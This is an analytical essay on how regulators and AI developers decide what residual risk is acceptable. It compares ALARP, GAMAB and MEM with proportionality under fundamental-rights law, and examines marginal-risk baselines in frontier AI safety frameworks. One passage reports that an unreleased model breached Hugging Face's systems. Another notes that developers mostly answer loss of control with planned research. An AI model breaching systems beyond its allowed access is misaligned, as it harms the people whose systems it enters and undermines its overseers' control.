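Parts of ALARP still work without a price on harm. An authority can set a separate upper limit for each kind of harm. For harms that can't be expressed as a rate, it can use benchmark cases, such as ruling out cameras that film living rooms but examining cameras in crowds more closely. Employers can also follow good practice without calculating anything. The test of gross disproportion does need a price on harm, but a range may be enough. Suppose people agree only that a wrongful refusal does between 100 and 1,000 euros of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the office must still have a caseworker check every refusal, because that check is compulsory at any price of 90 euros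 or more. For the bank-records software, the same range puts the most harm that monitoring may do to each claimant at between 1 and 10 euros, and the office would still have to find out what privacy is worth to claimants.

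## Whether a risk to a fundamental right can be acceptable

Before buying the bank-records software, the benefits office would have to find out how much claimants mind the monitoring. Many human rights lawyers would say that the office should not weigh claimants' objections against the software's benefits at all. In their view, a fundamental right exists to stop others from trading away a person's interests for their own gain, so a violation does not become acceptable because few people suffer it.

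If they are right, Article 9 of the AI Act is confused, because it requires providers to protect fundamental rights and also to judge how much risk to those rights may remain. A post at Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this procedure "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

### The case against any residual rate

The argument starts from the premise that an office either fully respects a person's right or violates it. A violation also wrongs that person in particular, so benefits to others do not cancel it, just as a burglar does not undo a burglary by giving the proceeds to charity. A provider that accepts a residual rate of violations knows that its system will wrong some people and goes ahead because others gain. The argument concludes that the only acceptable rate of violations is zero.

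Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, has criticised the EU's AI Act on fundamental rights grounds since the Commission proposed it. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha 2021), which she co-wrote, objected that the proposal left providers too much discretion over politically charged matters, and blamed a "poor understanding of fundamental rights". MacLaren, Ceross, Yeung and colleagues (2024) define harm as an interference with a fundamental right and describe real AI systems that caused it. After the Act became law, Smuha and Yeung warned in *The European Union's AI Act* that it might protect rights far less than it promises.

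Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the full argument. They treat fundamental rights as moral boundaries that a state may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances, so measuring risks to these rights on a sliding scale gives the false impression that a state may suspend a right by degrees. If regulators accept that some percentage of the population will face a risk to a fundamental right, they accept in effect that these people do not have equal moral worth. Error rates are residual risks of this kind, because some percentage of people may still suffer discrimination from a system that its provider has certified as conforming to the Act.

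They want lawmakers to define the applications and contexts in which nobody may trade a right away or accept the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than ban all residual risk. Where a right protects the minimum a person needs to live with dignity, they think any remaining impact should count as unacceptable and require further remedies.

### Interferences, violations and honest mistakes

Governments often interfere with a right without violating it. A tax inspector who reads a taxpayer's bank statements interferes with her privacy, and so does a police officer who searches her house with a warrant. Neither violates her rights if the law justifies the intrusion, and either intrusion can be larger or smaller. The draft European standard counts every interference as a harm, even a justified one, so a limit of zero harm would prohibit even passport control.

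The sample of the draft at iTeh Standards distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in a state of emergency, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be interfered with under certain conditions. In European law, the freedoms from torture and slavery are absolute. The objection is correct for these rights. A developer may not, for example, set a tolerable number of people for an interrogation system to torture each year.

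A defender of the objection can accept justified interferences with a right and still insist on zero violations. A wrongful refusal looks like a violation, because the office owed the claimant money and had no good reason to withhold it. But people also make such mistakes, even in institutions meant to protect rights. Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1% of defendants sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Courts could eliminate wrongful convictions only by convicting nobody, and that would abandon the victims of crime, who have rights too. So the law gives a defendant the right to an impartial court, a defence and an appeal, but not to an infallible verdict. A claimant plausibly has a similar right to a careful decision, reasons for it and a way to have it corrected.

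This reply does not justify leaving a known mistake uncorrected. A judge who learns that a prisoner is innocent cannot justify keeping him in prison by pointing out that the court's error rate is within its limit. Society accepts in advance that some verdicts will be wrong, but it does not accept a verdict that it knows is wrong. The same should hold for software, even if a low enough error rate can be a reason to deploy it. An office with no working appeals process therefore cannot defend its errors by comparing itself to the courts.

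The excuse also applies only to honest mistakes. The AI system in the benefits office wrongly refuses 20% of a minority and 1.1% of everyone else. Its developer may not have intended this, but once the office has seen these figures and keeps using the system, the next wrongful refusal is closer to a policy than to an honest mistake.

The point about equal moral worth also depends on how the risk is spread. If every claimant faces the same 3% chance of a wrongful refusal, the office ranks no claimant below another. People who never claim benefits save some tax and bear none of the risk, and Orwat and colleagues complain that such gaps between those who gain and those who bear the risk have been little discussed. Still, an evenly spread 3% does not obviously deny anyone's equal worth. That is much harder to say to the minority, who are refused more often as outcomes improve for everyone else.

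### What a lower error rate cannot repair

Some objections to automated decisions apply even when the decisions are correct. Under the "object formula" in German constitutional law, treating a person as a mere object or instrument harms her dignity. Orwat and colleagues apply this formula to systems that use group data to sort people into preset categories. A fully automated system tends to consider nothing else about the person, and an algorithm cannot give reasons that she could contest. They cite a Finnish tribunal that prohibited a lender from relying only on protected characteristics in automated credit decisions. The tribunal also found statistics about other people inadequate for judging an individual applicant's creditworthiness.

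On this view, a system that never made a mistake could still fail to treat people properly. Measuring risk as probability times severity is then of little use, because the fault lies in the procedure. The remedy is to change the procedure, for example by giving a caseworker the time and authority to hear about a claimant's circumstances and explain the decision to her.

Orwat and colleagues concede two points that count against making this a general limit on AI. Human caseworkers also reduce people to file numbers, and nobody has yet worked out what dignity requires in enough detail for a risk assessment. An assessor can list conditions that rule out automation, such as when a decent life depends on the outcome and nobody can explain the criteria to the people affected, but those conditions will not be numerical.

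### The proportionality test

European law already has a test for which interferences with qualified rights to allow. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits a limitation only if the law provides for it and it respects the essence of the right. The limitation must also be proportionate and necessary, and it must serve either an aim of general interest that the EU recognises or the need to protect other people's rights.

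In the invented bank-records example, software reads the bank transactions of all 100,000 claimants and prevents 1,000 wrongful refusals a year.

A court would first look for a law that allows the monitoring and sets clear limits on it; a paragraph in the office's risk file would not be enough. It would then consider whether the monitoring destroys the essence of privacy, the core that no aim can justify taking away. In 2015, in a dispute over data transfers to the United States, the EU Court of Justice held that general access by public authorities to the content of electronic communications compromises that essence. Bank transactions reveal a great deal about someone's life, but a court might well decide that monitoring them leaves the essence of privacy intact.

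The next step is to assess the aim and the means. Paying people what the state owes them is a legitimate aim, and the software serves it if it prevents refusals. Evidence is needed to show that it does. Orwat and colleagues caution that research has not shown in every respect that automated decisions are more efficient, accurate or objective than human ones.

The software would probably fail the necessity test, because a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. Earlier in the example, having a caseworker check every refusal also prevented 1,000 mistakes a year, without using anyone's bank records. Even if the office had to use bank data, it could limit itself to the records of claimants it was about to refuse, and read them only if the claimants agreed.

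If no such alternative existed, the court would still have to weigh the interference with 100,000 people against the benefit to 1,000. The office wanted to make this trade between two rights, and the law allows it, but only after the other conditions have ruled out unnecessary trades. A severity scale can help at this point because the court can use it to estimate how bad the monitoring is without giving it a monetary value.

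### How far it resembles tolerability bands

Someone who knows the British framework will find much of this familiar.

| Stage under Article 52(1) | Nearest part of the British framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | None | A provider's own criteria are not a law |
| Essence of the right | Upper limit | The kind of interference matters, not how often it happens |
| Legitimate aim and suitable means | Benefits that make a risk worth tolerating | Only public aims and other people's rights count |
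| Necessity | Reasonable practicability | Savings carry much less weight |
| Fair balance | Gross disproportion | The court weighs the whole interference, not one more safeguard |

The British upper limit is a number to which HSE allows exceptions, whereas the essence of a right is not numerical and allows none. A programme that opened one person's letters for no reason could breach that essence, while one that recorded the travel of millions might not. Science is also less help in setting a limit here, which makes workplace chemical limits a weaker model for benefits software than they seemed. Orwat and colleagues point out that chemical limits can draw on measured relations between dose and illness. Research can show what causes a biased decision, but it can't establish how many such decisions are too many.

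Necessity and ALARP both require a search for a less harmful option, and anyone who wants to go ahead without it must justify doing so. Necessity is in a sense stricter, because it has no test of gross disproportion. Under the Charter, a less intrusive measure that works equally well must replace the more intrusive one.

Fundamental rights law also has no equivalent of the broadly acceptable band, because even a slight interference with a right needs a legal justification. In practice, that justification can be brief.

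The two tests differ most in whose sacrifice counts. Under ALARP, it is the employer's own. In the proportionality test, it is mainly that of the person whose right is at stake, and somebody else's savings do not automatically count against it. Suppose the bank-records software costs 50,000 euros a year (another invented figure). The office would save 850,000 euros by choosing it over the caseworkers' checks, or 8.50 euros per monitored claimant. An economist might accept that as a reason for the monitoring. A court would be reluctant, and the EU Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that budgetary considerations cannot by themselves justify sex discrimination. Courts do give money some weight, since an alternative that no office could afford is hardly an alternative, but they don't let a public body infringe a right merely because respecting it is expensive.

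Private firms can raise their costs on another ground, because the Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) use this freedom in trying to reconcile rights with risk measurement in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. In their reading of the Act, lawmakers first weigh the harm a system might do to rights against its purpose. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce risk against the burden on providers, deployers (those who use the systems) and regulators. The paper treats the risk that remains after regulation as the accepted risk.

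The best evidence from Gasiola and colleagues is the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception for medical and safety purposes. The interference is just as serious in the exceptional cases, so only the purpose can explain why lawmakers allow them. This shows that the Act balances interference with rights against its purpose, but not that a provider may balance it against its own profits. Gasiola and colleagues themselves worry about "risk hacking", in which firms choose measurements that put their systems in a lower risk class. They favour putting severity first when assessing risk, so that a grave harm is not disregarded because it is unlikely.

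The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act and Fundamental Right Protection* (2025) warns that every measure to protect rights other than privacy may have to be proportionate to the aim of letting AI systems move freely across the EU market. Protecting a right would then need to be justified instead of interfering with it, which reverses the burden of justification under both Article 52(1) and ALARP.

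### Five wrong matches out of six

The EU Court of Justice judged a real error rate in June 2022, in case C-817/19. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the details travellers give when booking a flight. Under an EU directive, airlines send these records to a government unit in each country. Software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals, and officials review each match before passing it on.

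The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 the reviewing officials had rejected at least five out of every six matches as wrong. According to the Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and officials forwarded 0.11%. For every million passengers, the software flagged about 5,900 and officials cleared about 4,800 of them.

Those figures make the system look terrible or rather good, depending on the denominator. About four in five of the people flagged in 2019 were cleared, but those cleared were less than half a percent of everyone who flew. A provider free to write its own acceptance criteria would surely choose the second figure, though neither measures how much harm a wrong match does.

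The Court upheld the directive but read it so narrowly that governments had to change their practice. It found the interference with privacy and data protection serious, but the essence of these rights was intact because the records covered only air travel and the directive prohibited the processing of sensitive data. The many wrong matches and the offenders the software missed made the system less suitable for its purpose, but not unsuitable, because it had led officials to some real suspects. Its suitability depended on human review, without which the error rate would have been very different.

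The Court narrowed the system mostly on grounds of necessity. Governments may use it only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They may not monitor all flights within the EU unless they face a real terrorist threat. They also may not keep every passenger's data for the full five years, because keeping it beyond six months requires objective evidence that the passenger might be a risk. The Court also excluded machine learning that changes the criteria without human review, partly because a traveller cannot effectively challenge a match that nobody can explain.

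The Court did not set a maximum error rate. It tolerated a very high one at a stage where an error usually meant that an official looked at a file. A benefits office could apply the same reasoning. A system that wrongly marks 3,000 claims for a second look by a caseworker is a nuisance, while one that wrongly stops 3,000 payments without warning leaves people unable to pay their rent. Both have the same error rate, so a limit on the rate alone would miss the consequences of an error, which the Court thought most important.

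Human review may also miss errors. If officials have to clear five out of six matches, they may get used to clearing them and overlook the sixth, or grow tired and accept matches without checking them. A provider that counts human review as a safeguard should measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Good deeds elsewhere

The premise that benefits to others do not cancel a wrong is more defensible than the demand for a zero rate. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies may do other things that support human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights throughout their operations". A firm that builds schools still has to stop using forced labour. The principles are not legally binding, though many companies say they follow them.

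The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights allow companies to set priorities. If a company can't deal with every impact at once, it should begin with the most severe and with those that would become irreversible if it waited. Severity depends on how grave the impact is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. So the principles let a company rank harms, but not offset harm to one person with good done to another.

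An AI system that lowers everybody's risk of a wrongful refusal doesn't need to offset one person's risk against another's. The system in the benefits office does, because it wrongly refuses 1,600 more people in the minority and 2,600 fewer in the majority. One could argue that it protects the right better overall, since both numbers concern the same right. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this reasoning in 1974, calling it a "utilitarianism of rights". He saw rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, not as a goal of minimising violations.

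Nozick's view is most persuasive when somebody proposes to wrong one person to stop others from committing wrongs. It is less decisive here because the office itself causes the refusals under both systems, so it is also responsible for the 2,600. That responsibility makes it hard to defend simply keeping the caseworkers, but it doesn't justify the AI system if the developer could retrain it to work for the minority. Whether such retraining is possible is a central question under discrimination law.

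### A ratio that opens an inquiry

In 1978, American federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests. Under these guidelines, regulators generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would count.

The benefits system narrowly passes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every claimant is entitled to the benefit. The office then pays 80% of the minority and 98.9% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.81. Yet a minority claimant is 18 times as likely to be wrongly refused. Comparing wrongful refusals makes this gap clear, but comparing payments doesn't, because most claimants in both groups are paid. Passing also does not clear the office, because the guidelines say a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically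 and practically significant, as it would be with 10,000 minority claimants.

Failing the four-fifths ratio also does not by itself make an employer liable. Under American employment law, an employer whose test produces a large enough disparity must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, it loses if the applicants can identify an alternative that would serve its needs with less discriminatory effect and it refuses to adopt it. Regulators therefore use the ratio to decide when to start asking questions. It does not set a level of acceptable discrimination, although people often use it that way.

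The US Supreme Court has also held that a good overall result does not excuse a step that disadvantages one group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion. The agency then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that the overall promotion rate was higher for Black candidates than for white candidates, about 23% against 13.5%. The Court held that this did not answer the claims of those who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals and not only the group. Under GAMAB, the overall promotion rate would have been enough to make the agency's process acceptable.

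The search for a less discriminatory alternative is especially useful for AI. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build many models with about the same accuracy but different effects on different groups, so companies should have a duty to look for the fairer ones. Such a duty would fill a gap in ALARP, because its formula doesn't reveal measures that nobody considered. Applicants can rarely search for alternatives because they don't have the data or the model. Federal enforcement has weakened since President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

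### What the draft standard adds

A provider in Europe might hope to find a version of this in Annex C of prEN 18228, which deals with fundamental rights. iTeh Standards and the German standards body DIN have published contents lists that show the annex's outline. The annex first covers how protection varies, including who is legally obliged to respect a right and the right's scope, strength and character. It then covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences and assess their extent. It takes up about five of the 67 pages in DIN's edition.

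That list of topics is sensible and fits the distinction between absolute and qualified rights in the definitions. But the annex is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance rather than requirements. Since the draft as a whole specifies no acceptable risk levels, the annex is unlikely to supply one.

Under the heading about legal obligations, no annex can solve the problem that the company deciding the residual risk may have no direct legal duty to the people affected. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. Private companies have to respect some rights directly, such as those in data protection and discrimination law, which the draft calls "privately enforceable". For other rights, a company selling software to a benefits office may have no such duty to the claimant, even though the office does. Orwat and colleagues describe how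 the provider can tell the office about the residual risk, and the office can fail to understand the warning or ignore it and later become the defendant in a discrimination case.

The company is also badly placed to run the proportionality test. Legislatures and the highest courts normally make these decisions, as Orwat and colleagues note, and the Act in effect hands many of them to private firms. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used the CE mark, the label found on products such as toys, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. They doubt that standards can certify such compliance, because it takes a court to determine whether somebody has violated a right. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts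 warn* reports that Yeung and her colleague Patricia Shaw want the Commission to preside over the rules for digital products that raise serious political disagreement, instead of leaving them to the standards bodies.

Public bodies must make their own assessment of how a high-risk AI system affects rights before they start using it. In December 2025, Denmark's national human rights institute and a European non-profit law centre published a guide to these assessments. According to ETUC's summary, the guide recommends structured deliberation on how severe and how likely the harms are, involving the people affected or their representatives. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, in FRA (2025), identifies decisions about public benefits and asylum as areas where AI can affect rights profoundly. The proportionality test fits better in the public body's assessment than in the provider's file, because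 the public body knows its purpose and its alternatives. But it may have already bought the system by then, and few public bodies will conclude that they should not have.

### GAMAB, MEM and ALARP as rules for rights

GAMAB cannot justify an interference with a right, because an office's past practice does not make the interference lawful. If the old caseworkers discriminated, a system that discriminates equally is still unlawful. The rule is still useful as a minimum condition. A system that makes more mistakes than the people it replaces, in total or for any group large enough to measure, is hard to defend as a suitable means to any end, so an office could reject it without further analysis.

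MEM is the worst of the three for rights, because it derives the acceptable risk from a background rate that is nobody's fault, and injustice has no such rate. The principle behind MEM is more valuable than its arithmetic, because it protects each person regardless of what others gain, as rights do. An authority could keep that protection by setting a maximum error rate for every group.

ALARP is the most useful principle if two conditions are met. Somebody with democratic authority must first decide that the purpose justifies interfering with the right at all, and absolute rights and the essence of other rights must replace the numerical upper limit. Within those boundaries, the duty to keep looking for a less harmful way to achieve the purpose is close to what a court means by necessity. The provider's savings should then count for very little against a less intrusive design that works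 as well. They may count for more when the choice is between two ways of reducing honest mistakes, for example when one option is a second caseworker's check that costs 900,000 euros and catches 200 errors.

Even there, a court's finding that an interference is proportionate will not last, because it depends on the technology and alternatives available at the time. Orwat and colleagues expect advances in AI to upset such balances as systems infer more from the same data. If next year's model can catch those 200 errors for a tenth of the price, the office no longer has a good reason to leave them uncorrected.

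## AI systems with no earlier technology to compare against

The benefits office could look up how often its caseworkers had made mistakes. Many AI systems have no such record because nobody did their work before, or nobody did nearly as much of it. GAMAB requires an existing system for comparison, so someone first has to decide what counts as equivalent.

### Replacement, scale and new functions

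The meaning of "equivalent existing system" is clear when a machine takes over a task from people and does about as much of it as they did. The benefits software decides the same 100,000 claims as the caseworkers, and a Waymo taxi drives on streets that people also drive on. People can argue about which drivers to compare the taxi with, but human driving is clearly the right comparison.

Comparison with earlier practice becomes less clear when a machine does a familiar task on a scale that people never could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office's investigators check 2,000 claimants for fraud each year and wrongly accuse 1% of them, or 20 people. Software then checks all 100,000 claimants every month and makes a false accusation in one check out of 10,000, or 120 false accusations in 1.2 million checks a year. The software's rate of false accusations per check is 100 times lower,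 but a claimant's yearly chance of being falsely accused rises from 0.02% to 0.12%.

Under GAMAB, the software passes if harm is measured per check and fails if it is measured per claimant. Measuring per claimant per year seems better, since a claimant has no reason to care how many checks it took to accuse her. Scale can also change the kind of harm. An investigator who reads a suspect's bank statements intrudes on one person, while software that reads everyone's puts a whole population under observation. This has no human equivalent, because no office ever had enough investigators to do it.

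A new function may have no earlier technology to compare against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concludes that the company's model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra replaces some of a security expert's own work. It lets an intelligence agency with thousands of targets do such work on a larger scale. A teenager with no training had nothing like it before. The same model can therefore belong to all three cases, depending on who uses it.

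### One model, five baselines

In another invented example, a company wants to release a general-purpose model and worries that people will use it to steal medical files. It runs a trial with groups of 100 volunteers who have basic programming skills, and gives each group different help. The volunteers have a week to break into a copy of a clinic's patient database. In the group that uses the new model, 20 succeed.

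| Baseline | Successes per 100 | What the new model adds | Verdict under GAMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 1 | +19 | Fails |
| A person with a search engine and public hacking tools | 6 | +14 | Fails |
| The company's previous model | 18 | +2 | Fails narrowly |
| The strongest competing model | 24 | −4 | Passes |
| A world without AI | No trial can measure this | Unknown | Unclear |

Comparing a person using AI with a person who has no tools exaggerates the risk AI adds, because anyone determined to steal files already has a search engine. A person with ordinary tools is a better baseline, but what counts as ordinary changes as AI spreads. Search engines, for example, now put AI-written answers above their results.

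The previous model is a convenient baseline because the company can test both models under the same conditions. But the company may have released that model without anyone deciding that 18 successes were acceptable. A difference of two successes could also easily be due to chance. To detect it reliably, the company would need about 6,000 volunteers in each group.

Only the comparison with the competing model results in a pass, although chance could easily explain that difference too. This comparison assumes that thieves can get the competitor's model and keep it. That is a safe assumption if anyone can download the model, but a competitor that runs it on its own servers could withdraw it at any time.

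Comparing a new model's release with a world without AI shows the effect on society as a whole, including defenders. Clinics can use the model to find and repair their own security flaws. Suppose thieves would break into 100 clinics a year if AI did not exist. The release might reduce that to 60 if clinics repair their systems quickly, or raise it to 300 if they are slow. This comparison is probably closest to what patients would want to know, but nobody can observe a world without AI, and estimating what would happen in one gets harder every year.

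### Marginal risk

Frontier developers use "marginal risk" to mean the difference between a model's risk and a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, found that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. In the clinic example, a company could report a marginal risk of +14 or −4 for the same model, depending on the baseline. Readers cannot compare two companies' figures without knowing each company's baseline.

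The review likens marginal risk to GAMAB, and both do subtract a reference system's risk from the new system's. But under GAMAB, French engineers have to use a reference system with a clean safety record, whereas a frontier developer can choose its own baseline, including a competitor's model whose risk no authority has ever accepted.

The subtraction also goes wrong when two developers use each other as baselines. Suppose companies A and B each plan to release a model with which 30 of the 100 volunteers would succeed, compared with 6 using only ordinary tools. If each company treats the other's model as already available, each can report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have raised the number of successes by 24.

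A defender of marginal risk would say that it fits the decision a company actually faces. Once B's model is available, A protects no clinic by withholding its own, and it gives up whatever good that model would do. This is a fair point about what A should do on its own, provided that B's decision does not depend on A's. Often it will, because companies hurry when a rival is about to release something. Patients are also exposed to the 30 however the companies divide the responsibility, and that risk may be unacceptable even if A does not add to it.

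### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually explicit about moving from absolute to marginal risk. The company had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if others do not.

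Version 3.4, still current in early December, describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends on those risks being unavoidable, but a government could prevent a competitor's release even though Anthropic cannot.

Under the policy, if risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, its risk report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat,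 so readers should be able to see both the marginal and absolute figures.

Anthropic also commits to matching its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would delay its own models until it had done so. But all these commitments concern catastrophes. The company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects, so the commitments probably wouldn't cover a theft of files from one clinic.

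Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

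This clause would do little damage if every developer followed it, because no developer could drop to the level of another. But if one developer has no such rule, its safeguards become the reference point, and the others may settle just above them.

The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra in September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

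Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented its safeguards partly as recommendations to the industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 developers' frameworks and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which they warned could lead developers to weaken their standards collectively. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That seems right, but the remaining risk does not become acceptable because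 a company admits it cannot reach an acceptable level alone.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a company allows each new model to be up to 5% riskier than the last. If the first model has risk R₀, the risk after n further releases can reach

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If each model is allowed to be up to 5% riskier than the one before, risk can rise by 63% over ten releases and by 165% over 20. If two companies each use the other's latest model as the baseline, they can reach the tenth release in half the time.

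GAMAB allows no increase in risk, so in theory it prevents risk from drifting upward from one model to the next. In practice, a company can only show that a new model is not measurably worse. Most trials with 100 volunteers in each group would fail to detect an increase in the true success rate from 20% to 25%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

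A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from adding up across models. If every model must stay within 5% of the first model's risk, a second 5% increase exceeds the limit. Anthropic uses a roughly fixed baseline in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use a model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework compared some biological risks with what people could do using the tools of 2021.

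But fixed baselines become outdated. Search engines have changed since 2021, and each year it is harder to find volunteers who learned to program without AI. Clinics have also changed their defences, so an old success rate may be as poor a guide to the present as MEM's figure from the 1980s.

Even with a fixed date, a developer has to choose between comparing with the past and comparing with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI progress has become twice as fast. If AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress is much faster than it would be without them, but no faster than before. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this case would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect a dramatic acceleration.

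French transport practice suggests a compromise in which the baseline can move only towards greater safety. For AI, the limit could be the lowest risk that any accepted model has achieved. If three successive models had success rates of 20%, 16% and 19% in the clinic trial, the third would fail, even though it is safer than the first. Developers of general-purpose models would find this hard to meet, because the skills that help a thief also help a clinic's security staff. They would have to offset each gain in such skills with better safeguards. I expect many would argue that the extra benefits justify some extra risk, which ALARP allows but GAMAB does not.

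### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The EU's version of a comparison with earlier models is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide published in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its chapter on safety and security, which applies to models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or the manipulation of whole populations.

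Under the code, a company may treat a model as a safe reference for a particular risk on three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through a full risk assessment, its provider has judged the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models and for those on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).
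- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. The company must also know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk, and must allow a safety margin for what it does not know. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

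In return, the company does not need independent outsiders to evaluate the new model for that risk before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it also does not have to publish summaries or give outside evaluators free access after release. The company must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and apply its own acceptance criteria, which a later section covers.

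This is GAMAB in outline, since a new product benefits from being no worse than one that has already passed. It is stricter in some ways. The company compares each risk separately, so it cannot use less manipulation to offset greater help with cyberattacks. Every score must be equal or lower, so there is also no need to weight one score against another. Few companies will give a competitor their parameters and assessment data, so the code largely rules out competitors' models as baselines, which removes the only pass in the clinic example's table.

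The code's comparison with a reference model is weaker in other ways. A model that was on sale before the code appeared can qualify as a reference without a clean record in service, unless there is some reason to think it unsafe. The benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, not how often people come to harm. A new model with the same scores but ten times as many users could do much more damage. The code lists the number of users as a source of risk, so a careful company should notice this, but not from the scores alone.

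The code also lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, so small increases in risk could add up over successive models. Its definition of a reference model limits this. The reference must have gone through the full assessment process or date from before July 2025, so on a natural reading, if a company skips parts of the assessment for one model, it cannot use that model as the reference for the next.

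The provision will mostly help smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. A company's most advanced model usually scores higher than its predecessor, so the models with the newest functions will seldom qualify. That is sensible, but the code's comparison then cannot be used for the systems that most lack a precedent.

### What railways do without a reference system

Railway engineers sometimes have no earlier system to compare against either. Regulation 402/2013, which sets a common EU method for assessing changes to the railways, lets a company show that the risk from a hazard is acceptable by applying recognised codes of practice, comparing its system with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses an approach for each hazard, and an independent body assesses the work. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still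 qualify for approval. If no such system exists, the company can use either of the other two approaches.

Railway engineers may treat a risk as acceptable without calculating it if a code of practice fully controls the hazard. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway sector. For AI, codes of practice are most promising when a new technology is used for work that already carries established responsibilities. Public offices, for example, have long had to give reasons for their decisions, hear the people affected and correct mistakes. Those practices apply to a fraud-detection system even if no one has run a similar one.

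The route also works for parts of frontier AI. The European code gives fairly concrete instructions for protecting unreleased models from theft, such as encrypting their parameters, keeping a register of every copy and reviewing access at least every six months. Developers have much less guidance on harm that users do with a released model, or that a model does by itself. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score only 54%. Developers typically addressed loss of control over a model by describing research they hoped to do. Practices against these harms are shared by too few companies to count as "widely recognised".

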